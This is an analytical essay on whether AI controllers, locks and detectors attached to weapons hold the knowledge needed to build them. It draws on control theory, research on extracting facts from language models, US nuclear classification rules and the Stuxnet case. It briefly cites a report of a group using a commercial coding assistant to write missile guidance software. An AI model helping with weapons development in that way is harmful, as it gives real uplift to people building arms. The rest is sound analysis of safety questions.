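# Does an AI system that controls or guards a weapon know how to build it?

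## What building, operating and guarding a weapon each require knowing

People sometimes infer that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that operates or guards a weapon must contain the knowledge needed to build it. If so, every AI system that a military connects to a weapon could leak that knowledge, and so could every filter that a company trains to catch people asking how to make one. If not, people are worrying partly about the wrong systems, and systems that nobody thinks of as weapons technology may deserve more concern.

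The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, reports in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study that drew on a survey and a workshop of weapons specialists, reports that several nuclear-armed states are trying out or using AI in early warning and targeting.

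Here, an AI system "knows" something if it holds the information in some form, whether or not it understands anything.

### Engineers, drivers and locksmiths

The engineer who designs a car's engine knows how it works, its dimensions and materials, and how to manufacture it. The driver knows the pedals, the gears and what the warning lights mean. The locksmith who fits a door lock knows how to keep strangers out and what a forced lock looks like.

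*Design knowledge* is what someone needs to make a working weapon: its principles, dimensions, materials and manufacturing steps. *Operating knowledge* is what someone needs to store, maintain, aim, arm or fire an existing weapon. *Guarding knowledge* is what someone needs to prevent unauthorised use of a weapon or to recognise attempts to make one.

One person can have all of these kinds of knowledge, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. The locksmith knows a design, but it is the design of the lock. A customs officer who looks for smuggled engine parts is also a kind of guard, and has to know something about what goes into an engine. So a guard may need to know almost nothing about the guarded object or quite a lot, depending on the job.

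The US Department of Defense officially distinguishes what nuclear weapon designers know from most of what the weapon's users handle. DOE's *Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information (CNWDI)*, a definition on a Department of Energy website, defines the design category as secret data on the theory of operation of a nuclear weapon or the design of its components. The category excludes arming, fuzing and firing systems, as well as components that military personnel set, maintain, operate, test or replace. It is narrower than design knowledge in the sense used here, since anyone building a complete weapon would also need a firing system. Information outside the category may still be secret.

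Two experiments from the 1980s used an imaginary weapon to test how much an operator gains from knowing what is inside a device. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people ten procedures for a panel of switches, buttons and lights. The goal was to make one light flash. Half of them first studied a diagram and a short explanation, which said that the panel fired the "phaser bank" of the starship in *Star Trek*. The other half learned the switch settings by rote, without being told it was a weapon, and still learned to operate the panel. When asked later what the device was, one of them suggested a security board. The explanation did help, though. People who had it took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure and got 80% of later test trials right, compared with 270 seconds and 67% for the rote learners.

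Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then tested which part of the explanation helped people operate the weapon. Some participants learned which control connected to which component. Others read about the weapon's invented physics and its purpose, but nothing about the controls. All of them had to work out the firing procedures themselves. People with the wiring information tried 6.3 actions on average before they succeeded, and people without it tried 21.0. The physics and purpose made no statistically significant difference, and among people who had the wiring information the average was 6.3 with or without them. Each of the two groups that lacked the wiring information had only five members, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the panel was far simpler than a real weapon. Even so, these operators used knowledge of how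 the parts inside the device were connected, which nobody could build the device from.

People have trouble separating knowing how to use a device from knowing how it works, even when judging their own knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) asked 329 students how well they understood the workings of 41 devices, from cars to staplers. Students who saw each device whole rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw it with its parts exposed rated theirs at 4.22. Zemla and Corral propose that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how its parts produce the result, until seeing the parts reminds them of the difference. Earlier work by Rozenblit and Keil, summarised in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, found that people overrate their grasp of mechanisms more than their grasp of procedures such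 as cooking pasta. Participants in these studies were judging their own understanding, not a machine's. It is a plausible conjecture that someone who mistakes skill at driving for knowledge of engines will make the same mistake about an AI system.

### Controllers, locks and detectors

The inference covers systems that do quite different jobs. A *controller* acts on a device by taking in readings, such as a missile's speed and heading, and sending out commands, such as a change in the angle of a fin. A *lock* or *monitor* permits or blocks the use of a device. The standard example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. A *detector* screens text, orders or objects for signs of weapon-making. Many detectors are classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a category such as "concerning"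 or "benign". One example sorts chatbot conversations by whether they raise concern about nuclear weapons.

A system that controls or guards a weapon does not necessarily have its makers' knowledge, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, engineers have to know where in a warhead to fit a coded lock, but the lock only has to compare one string of digits with another.

Programmers write the rules of a conventional computer program by hand, so someone could read the code to find out whether it contains design details such as a warhead's dimensions. Many AI systems instead run on neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strengths of these connections are the network's *weights*, numbers that determine what the network does with an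 input.

Training sets a network's weights. To train a detector, for instance, developers give the network a text with a known label and let it produce an answer. If the answer is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the next answer will be closer. They repeat this over many examples. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained in much the same way, but to predict the next piece of a text. To do that well, it has to absorb much of what the texts contain. Nobody writes a fact into a chosen place in the network, and training doesn't produce a list of the facts it has absorbed, so people can disagree about what a network holds even when they have all of its weights.

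### Where the inference can break

The feared conclusion needs each of the following to be true:

1. Doing the job requires the system to hold a model of the weapon, in the sense of some internal stand-in for how the weapon behaves.
2. That model includes design knowledge.
3. Someone could get the knowledge out of the system and use it.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. A lock that compares codes needs no model of the weapon. There is more support for the claim that a controller needs a model, including a result in control theory called the good regulator theorem. But a controller could have a model and still lack design knowledge. An autopilot may have an accurate model of how fast a missile turns when a fin moves, but no information about what the fin is made of or how a factory makes it. The people at Kieras's panel also had a model without design knowledge. A detector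 might learn real design knowledge in training and still give its users only a one-word verdict.

An AI system that controls or guards a weapon does not necessarily know how to build it, though it may have learned how in some other way.

The last claim in the list combines three separate conditions. Information is *present* in a system if the weights contain it in some form. It is *extractable* if someone can retrieve it with the access and effort available to them. It amounts to a *useful capability* if it helps a real person do something they otherwise couldn't do, or couldn't do as well.

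Researchers have shown in the laboratory that a language model can contain a fact without being able to use it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on a single biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, answered 9.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.6% for models trained on five biographies per person that varied in wording and order. The models trained on single biographies had linked a person's employer to the preceding sentences, and only those trained on varied biographies had linked it to the person's name.

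Large commercial models show a milder version of this. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied it when given the text that preceded it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all of four differently worded questions, two of which asked about the relation in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

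A model can hold information that it fails to give even when asked many times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three smaller models about 1,700 questions and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, this classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

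The experiments tested facts about spouses, authors and record labels, and the results may differ for weapon designs. Still, they show that asking a model a question about weapons is not a reliable test of what it knows, because a model that fails to answer may still hold the answer. They also show that extracting the answer depends on a person's access to the model. Someone with only a chat window can rephrase the question, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can look inside the model or train it further.

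Even after someone extracts weapons knowledge from an AI system, much of the difficulty of using it lies outside the computer. Bajema and Zarka stress tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Materials and equipment are further obstacles. The specialists Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that a person who needs AI to answer basic technical questions could put the answers into practice. This is expert judgement, and they acknowledge that robotics and better models could change it. Developers have been less sure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out helping novices to make biological or chemical weapons. Settling such cases would require measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a tool than with the resources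 they would otherwise have.

### Data, inputs and capacity

A rival explanation is that an AI system's knowledge comes from its training data and from the inputs it receives in use, such as a pasted document or a database it can search. The network's capacity limits how much it can hold. On this view, the system's job affects what it knows only by affecting its training data, inputs or capacity.

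Bajema and Zarka focus their analysis on data, contrasting narrow tools, which developers train on curated data for one task, with general ones that learn from text across the internet. Suppose an army connects a gun turret to a small network trained only on the turret's sensor readings, then replaces that network with a general chatbot. The chatbot has the same role, but it also has whatever knowledge it absorbed from chemistry textbooks and military histories before the army connected it to the turret.

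A network's storage capacity can be roughly measured. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models on random data, which can only be memorized, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a model's parameters are mostly its weights). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range across such estimates at 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits, a network with 100,000 weights could hold about 45 kilobytes, or about fifteen pages of plain text, and one with 100 billion weights could hold a million times as much. These figures are upper limits, and because they come from language models, they may not carry over exactly to a network that steers something. Fifteen pages is too little for a library of weapons engineering, but it could hold a few sensitive numbers if the training data contained them.

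The rival explanation also predicts that a system can help build weapons without having one to operate or guard, and this has happened. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic on a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code, the company's general programming tool, to write guidance and control software for rockets and missiles. Building and operating overlap somewhat in this case, because anyone who builds a guided missile has to make its controller.

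An AI system that controls or guards a weapon may still know something about how to build it, because its job often determines what data it is trained on. A network that steers a missile has to learn how the missile moves, and a detector has to learn to tell a dangerous plan from a harmless one. How much design knowledge a system picks up in the process probably varies from job to job.

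## What a controller has to know about the thing it controls

The best theoretical support for the inference comes from control theory, the study of how to keep machines and processes in a desired condition. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that controlling a complex system well requires building a model of it, intentionally or not, a result now called the good regulator theorem. If the theorem proved what the title claims, a missile's autopilot would have to contain a model of the missile. The only remaining questions would be whether that model included design knowledge and whether anyone could extract it.

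The theorem is much weaker than its title, but since 2025 researchers have proved stronger results about AI agents. These results do support the claim that a sufficiently versatile controller has a model of how the device it controls responds to commands.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with four variables. D stands for disturbances from outside, S for events in the system under control, R for the regulator's actions and Z for the outcomes. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The wind and the angle of the bird's flight belong to D, the movements of bird and gun to S, what happens in the hunter's brain to R, and hits and misses to Z. A fixed rule, ψ, gives the outcome for every combination of an action and an event, so z = ψ(r, s).

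They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Their measure of variation is entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If the same outcome always occurs, the entropy is zero. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and two outcomes with probabilities of 60% and 40% have about 0.97 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good or bad, so a faulty heater that kills the plants in a greenhouse by keeping it at exactly 90 °C is a perfect regulator by this measure.

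Conant and Ashby proved that the action of the simplest regulator with the lowest possible H(Z) is a function of the system's state, r = h(s). This regulator does the same thing whenever the system is in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator has reached the lowest possible entropy, but that in some state s it sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome, z₂. Taking the action with the more common outcome slightly more often, and the other slightly less often, would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy. That is impossible, because the entropy is already as low as it can be. So in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes lead to the same outcome. Alternating between them has no benefit, and the simplest optimal regulator takes only one action in each state. The function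 h maps each state to that action.

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping h". They concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in this sense, but call them unnecessarily complex.

### Why the theorem is weaker than its title

Most people would not call h a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that h could be a constant function, which assigns the same action to every state. A pump that runs at one speed day and night would qualify if that speed gave the steadiest outcome. A regulator that copied its reading of the system straight to its output would qualify too.

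The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the state of the system. Real controllers usually work from partial and noisy readings. An ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, but not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby mention a controller of this kind, the centre in a cow's brain that raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. They consider such regulation inferior because an error has to occur before anything corrects it. They concentrate on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly, which many working controllers don't do.

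Specialists know these objections well. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit John Baez and John Wentworth with pointing out in earlier blog posts that the theorem does not prove what its title claims. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, write that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

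The 1970 theorem therefore supports very little about what a weapon's controller must know. A controller could satisfy the theorem with a table that lists one action for each reading. Someone who stole the table would learn how the controller responds to each reading, and could perhaps work out something about the weapon from that, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the table to describe the weapon.

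### Two attempts to repair it

Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model in a more ordinary sense. In this version, the regulator observes some data, X, and keeps a summary of them, M. Later it receives more data, Y, which determine its task, and it has to act on M and Y alone. It has to achieve the highest expected utility it can, and M has to be as small as possible without making its decisions any worse.

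A caretaker who inspects a building in the morning might leave a note for a colleague on the afternoon shift. If the colleague only has to decide whether to switch off the boiler, the note can be one word. If tenants may ask for anything in any room, the note has to cover the condition of the whole building, but it can leave out details that wouldn't affect any request, such as the order in which the caretaker visited the rooms.

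Wentworth's theorem describes the smallest summary of its observations that a regulator needs to choose the best action for every task. If the range of possible tasks is rich enough, this summary is equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each state of the system given those observations. If two sets of observations imply different probabilities, at least one task will require different actions in the two cases, so the summary has to distinguish them. If they imply the same probabilities, the same actions are best for every task, so the summary doesn't need to distinguish them.

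The change from entropy to expected utility matters mathematically because a regulator that maximises expected utility can choose its best action separately for each observation. Entropy depends on the whole spread of outcomes, so an action taken after one observation can change which action is best after another. Wentworth left open whether a simpler version of the repair, without the two instalments, would also hold for entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, takes up that question.

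Here a controller needs a model because it has to handle a variety of tasks. A controller with a single narrow job may need to store almost nothing, while one that must be ready for many different requests needs to store a good deal. Even then, S includes only the parts of the system's state that matter to those requests. The caretaker's note, for example, lists which radiators are hot and doesn't need to include how a foundry cast them.

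Virgo and colleagues' approach applies to every good regulator, but it redefines what it means to have a model. An observer decides which situations are acceptable, such as a room temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C. An agent counts as a good regulator if, from some set of starting situations, the agent and its environment never leave the acceptable range as they interact.

The observer can now assign to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the conditions that can accompany that state within the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings. After each reading, the new belief includes every condition that a careful reasoner who started with the old belief would consider possible. The agent's actions also make sense given its beliefs, because it always believes that the situation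 is acceptable.

The theorem does not assume that the regulator is simple or sees the whole system, so even a doorstop counts as having a model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer assigns it one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is in one of the positions that a doorstop can deal with. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They stress that a model of this kind belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Such a model is not evidence of stored information, since the doorstop has nowhere to keep a description of the door.

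### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the inference firmer support. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, and that someone could reconstruct the model by watching the agent's choices.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions along with their results, among other things, as systems given that name. Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly. They describe an environment by its possible states, the actions available to the agent and a set of *transition probabilities*, each of which is the probability that taking action a in state s will lead to state s′. In their definition, a world model is an approximation of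 these probabilities.

The agents in the theorem pursue goals made of steps, such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then reaching another state. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. Some goals can be met by completing either of two sequences. Richens and colleagues assume a *regret bound*, which means that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to that best agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

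If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate gets more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. For any failure rate below 100%, the error can become arbitrarily small if the agent handles long enough goals.

The method recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticking door 70% of the time, and someone wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone. They give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door 100 separate times and have it open at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm, then do the same and have the door open more than k times. A competent robot raises its right arm if k is 50, because the door will almost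 certainly open more often than that, and its left arm if k is 90. The person repeats the offer with different values of k to find where the robot's choice switches. A robot that always takes the better bet switches at 70, and dividing by 100 gives the probability.

Each attempt at the door adds two steps to the goal and raising an arm adds one, so the goal has a depth of 201. With a failure rate of 10%, the formula puts the estimate within about 0.05 of the true value. The questioner doesn't have to look inside the robot. The same procedure works on any agent that meets the assumptions, however its developers built or trained it.

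The theorem's assumptions are fairly strict. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time. The agent sees the full state of the environment and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The regret bound covers all goals up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset. The theorem establishes that the agent's behaviour encodes the probabilities, but not whether the agent uses them to plan.

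Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that only pursue immediate goals. Even if such an agent is perfect at every goal it can reach with its next action, its choices put no bounds on the transition probabilities. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, and doesn't need to know how likely that is. Many simple controllers are more like this agent than like the robot at the door.

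The team trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. At least in a small environment, then, researchers can recover a good model from an agent that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

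### Randomness, hidden states and gaps

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. Agents may choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. At one half the method fails, because an agent could meet the bound by tossing a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would not show which bet was better. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large.

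The estimates are less precise for agents that randomise. For the sticking door, with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be as large as about 0.07 under Cifuentes's formula, instead of 0.05. Another of his results extends the theorem to less capable agents, because it needs only goals with two alternative sequences each. The original proof combines an enormous number of sequences into a single goal.

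Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. Surprisingly, the extension covers even an agent that cannot tell any two states apart. It does so because his goals refer to the true states, even though the agent never sees them. An agent with no useful readings can wander at random until the required events have happened. Its only decision that matters is which bet to take at the start, and it has to know the hidden probabilities to choose well. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to the agent's own readings, it could perform perfectly without knowing those probabilities. A weapon's controller usually works towards goals that its developers can express in sensor readings, so this exception may be closer to practice than the theorem is.

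An agent's model can also be accurate in some places and wrong in others. Lu, Wu and colleagues prove in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that an imperfect agent that reacts only to the current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Instead of assuming general competence, they then test each transition separately. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its behaviour must reflect an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. For other transitions, its behaviour does not show what its model is, or whether it has one.

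They demonstrated this in a simulated maze with 625 positions. The agent found nearly the best route to a key and a door placed where it had passed their test, but it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and some paper where it had failed. To run the test, the examiner needs a reliable figure for the true probability from a simulator, recorded data or measurements.

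An agent may also learn more about how its environment behaves than its goals mention. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn the value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward they can expect to collect after taking it. In general, different environments can produce exactly the same values. In a maze with a single goal, for example, a position's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so the values do not show which of two equally distant positions a move leads to.

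Adding goals removes the ambiguity, because two positions that are equally far from one goal are usually at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues developed a method that searches for the environment most consistent with an agent's values. In a simulated building with four rooms, they recovered an almost perfect model from one goal when the result of every move was certain. They needed four goals when a wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported.

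They also tested a simulated robot arm that had learned to reach for four target positions. The model they extracted was also accurate about the arm's speed, although no reward had depended on speed. They could even train a new controller inside the model to bring the arm to chosen speeds. This matters for weapon controllers because a list of a controller's training goals is not a complete list of what it has learned. Still, the extra knowledge was about how the arm moves, since speed is part of the arm's state and affects where it goes next. Letcher and colleagues recovered nothing about what the arm is made of.

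The theorems of Richens, Cifuentes and Lu have the same limit. They concern probabilities of moving between states, and the person who describes the environment decides what counts as a state. If the states are positions and speeds, a perfect world model predicts positions and speeds. It contains the thickness of a casing only if thickness is one of the state variables or can be calculated from them.

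### Water or oil

A controller can learn how a device responds without learning what is inside it. Suppose a controller reads the temperature of the liquid in a tank and sets the power of an electric heater. Two numbers describe the tank's response. Its *heat capacity*, C, is the energy needed to warm the contents by one degree, here 20,000 joules per kelvin (J/K). Its *thermal resistance*, R, measures how well the tank holds its heat. Here it is 0.05 kelvins per watt (K/W), so each watt of steady heating keeps the liquid another 0.05 degrees above room temperature.

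If the liquid is well mixed, its temperature T follows the equation

C × dT/dt = P − (T − T_room)/R

The left side of the equation is the rate at which the liquid stores heat. On the right, P is the heater's power and the other term is the rate at which heat escapes into the room. The *time constant*, R × C = 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 seconds, determines how quickly the tank responds.

With the room at 20 °C and the heater at 800 watts, the liquid will settle 800 × 0.05 = 40 degrees above room temperature, at 60 °C. After 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, it will have risen 63% of the way, to about 45 °C. A controller with accurate values of R and C has an excellent model of the tank by the standards of control theory, because it can predict the temperature at any later time for any heater setting.

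It still cannot determine what the tank contains. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so 4.8 kilograms of water have a heat capacity of about 20,000 J/K. Ten kilograms of an oil that needs 2,000 joules per kilogram per degree have the same heat capacity. The two tanks are identical in the equation and produce the same temperatures for every sequence of heater settings, so more data of this kind will not distinguish them. R is just as ambiguous, because a thin layer of a good insulator can hold in heat as well as a thick layer of a poor one.

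A controller that only measured the tank's temperature as it cooled with the heater off would learn even less. It could work out the time constant but not R and C separately, because a tank with half the heat capacity and twice the thermal resistance would cool at exactly the same rate. A simple thermostat, which switches the heater on below one temperature and off above another, doesn't need any of these numbers.

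The *internal model principle* in control theory does require even simple controllers to contain a model, but in its standard form this is a model of the disturbances that the controller has to cancel. If a steady draught cools the tank, a controller that corrects for it exactly needs a component that keeps supplying extra power after the error has disappeared. Engineers usually add an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. In that sense the controller contains a model of a constant draught, but it may contain no description of the tank.

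New tasks or sensors can change what a controller learns. If it had to heat the liquid to 120 °C at normal air pressure, water would boil at 100 °C while many oils would keep getting hotter, and the controller would have to account for the difference. A scale under the tank would also reveal the contents. To find out whether a controller could distinguish two designs, a developer would therefore have to consider all its readings and the full range of conditions in which it had operated.

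The same ambiguity affects a missile autopilot, because a heavier missile with larger fins can turn just as sharply as a lighter one with smaller fins. An adversary who knows how sharply a missile turns can still rule out designs that couldn't turn that sharply, just as someone who knows the tank's heat capacity can rule out 50 kilograms of water.

### A limit set by the training data

Information theory turns the point about the tank into a general rule. The *mutual information* between two things, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If the weights of a controller's neural network depend on the design of a device only through the training data, then

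I(design; weights) ≤ I(design; training data)

The *data processing inequality* implies that training can sort, combine or discard the information in the data about the weapon's design, but cannot add to it. The random elements of training, such as the starting values of the weights, don't change this as long as they are independent of the design.

Suppose that a tank is equally likely to be any of the following, and that all four have the same thermal resistance:

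| Contents | Approximate heat capacity |
|---|---|
| 4.8 kg of water | 20,000 J/K |
| 10 kg of oil | 20,000 J/K |
| 9.6 kg of water | 40,000 J/K |
| 20 kg of oil | 40,000 J/K |

Identifying one tank out of four takes 2 bits. Temperature readings and heater settings can reveal the heat capacity, which narrows the four tanks to two and so provides 1 bit. A network that learned from these data can hold at most 1 bit about which tank it controls, no matter how many weights it has or how long it trains. The network's storage capacity also limits what it can hold, but this matters only when that capacity is less than the information in the data.

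The inequality also explains why finding a world model inside a network can be weak evidence that the network learned it. Li and colleagues propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function can read some simplified state of the world from its internal activity. But they observe that if the same kind of function could read that state directly from the input, finding it in the network shows mainly that the network did not destroy it. So they call a world model "learned" only if no such function could read it from the input.

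In practice, nobody can calculate the mutual information between a real weapon design and a large set of sensor recordings, so the inequality is more useful as a guide to where to look. Engineers can inspect a controller's training data more easily than they can interpret its weights, and if the data contain no information about a design detail, the weights cannot have acquired that detail from the data.

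The inequality's condition is easy to break. An engineer might copy numbers from design documents into the controller's fixed settings, so that design information reaches the system without passing through the training data. A developer might start from a network already trained on other material, which then counts as training data too. The inequality also covers only the weights, not documents or databases the system can consult while running.

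Developers often train controllers in simulators because crashing real machines is expensive. An engineer who writes a simulator from blueprints may include the device's dimensions and materials, and some of these may affect the simulated readings in ways that the real sensors would never have picked up. The inequality still holds, but the training data then contain more about the design than recordings of the real device would.

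How much a controller reveals also depends on what an adversary already knows. The 1 bit in the tank controller does not identify the tank by itself. But someone who has learned from a delivery note that the tank contains water can use the heat capacity from the controller to work out that it holds 4.8 kilograms. Similarly, a weapon controller that holds very little information about a design could still be valuable to a state that already has most of the rest.

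### What Stuxnet's code revealed

Control code has revealed facts about a sensitive plant in at least one well-known case. Stuxnet was malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It attacked industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves, motors and other machinery, and interfered with the equipment only if it found a particular configuration. Analysts, including researchers at the security company Symantec and the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, took the code apart to identify that configuration.

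The code did not name its target, but it described how the target's machines were grouped, because it had to send commands to them in the right arrangement. Analysts found that this grouping matched public information about Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, some of it from international inspectors' reports. They had inferred which plant the code was for, and something about its layout, from instructions written only to control machinery.

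Stuxnet shows that control code can contain design knowledge, because its code reflected the layout of an enrichment plant. The layout is part of the plant's design, and someone who wanted to copy the plant would want to know it. But the case is limited evidence about AI controllers. People wrote Stuxnet by hand with a specific plant in mind, so they could put what they knew about it directly into the code, without any training data. Analysts could recognise the plant only because they had independent information about it. And nobody could learn from the layout how to manufacture one of the machines.

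The tank's controller has one heater and one thermometer, and it treats everything between them as a single unit. The enrichment plant's controller has to operate many separate machines, so its list of commands and readings is already a partial inventory. Replacing the names of the valves and sensors with arbitrary numbers would hide some of this. But if the controller has learned that opening valve 12 raises the pressure at sensor 30 and nowhere else, it has also learned something about where the pipes run.

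## How nuclear secrecy and export law separate use from design

Long before anyone connected an AI system to a nuclear weapon, governments had to decide how much the people who handle these weapons should know about building them. The United States keeps its designs secret but publishes the categories it uses to protect them. These categories show that soldiers can work with nuclear weapons without seeing the designs. They also show where officials have struggled to separate knowledge of how to use a weapon from knowledge of its design, most of all with locks.

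### Soldiers with designers' clearances

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created a category of secret information called *Restricted Data* and put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of it. The category covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material for power. Officials took this to mean that such information was secret from the moment it existed, without anyone having to classify it, and called it "born classified". The US Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997) notes that the phrase does not appear in the act.

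As the arsenal grew, the armed forces did more of the work of storing and maintaining the weapons and planning their use. Most of these people needed information about using the weapons, not about their design, according to the US Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review secret documents. But the 1946 act did not distinguish between the two, so all of them needed "Q" access, the same clearance as the designers. Military personnel changed posts often, and clearing them took too long to keep up.

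Congress fixed this when it revised the act in 1954. A new provision, now part of *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* in the US Code, allowed the commission and the Department of Defense to jointly remove data from the category. They had to agree that the data related primarily to the military use of atomic weapons and that the ordinary system for defence secrets could protect them adequately. The commission named this information *Formerly Restricted Data*. Despite its name, it is still secret. It includes the explosive yields of weapons, the number in the stockpile and where the military stores them.

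The 1954 change solved a staffing problem and was not meant to test what operators need to know. But it could work only if soldiers could do their jobs without the designs, and it has lasted more than 70 years.

Officials have been less successful at sorting individual facts. The 1997 working group wrote that Formerly Restricted Data, properly defined, reveals little about weapon design. But it found that over the years officials had put some design information in that category. Its main example was *use control*, the systems and procedures that allow authorised use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorised use. The group recommended abolishing the category and returning much of the use-control material to Restricted Data. One member, Stan Gooch of the military's Strategic Command, wanted to keep the category, which still exists, because no other category singled out information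 about military use.

### Design information and the people who may see it

Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information is a narrower military category within Restricted Data. It excludes firing systems and the parts that soldiers handle. DOE's definition also excludes limited-life components, which crews must replace during a weapon's service, and the total quantities of nuclear and explosive materials in a weapon.

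These exclusions affect who can see what. The US Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order approved on 5 August 2026, sets out the clearances that people need. At the Secret level, and for people who also need the information for their work, the rules are as follows:

| Secret-level information | Energy Department "L" clearance | Military Secret or Top Secret clearance, with a briefing on nuclear data | Military Top Secret clearance, with a further briefing on design information |
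|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly Restricted Data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other Restricted Data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information | No | No | Yes |

An officer with a Top Secret clearance can therefore read a great deal about nuclear weapons without being allowed to see how they work. The designers' Q clearance gives access to everything in the table.

The exclusions from the military's definition of critical design information match soldiers' duties better than they match how much a fact reveals. The definition leaves out total quantities and limited-life components, but the Department of Energy's booklet for reviewers lists amounts of nuclear material and the replacement intervals of limited-life components as design and manufacturing information. A crew that replaces a part on schedule has to know the schedule, even if an outsider might infer something from it. Access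 only to officially "non-design" information is therefore good evidence that a system lacks the central secrets, but the system may still have facts that would interest a designer.

### The orders of August 2026

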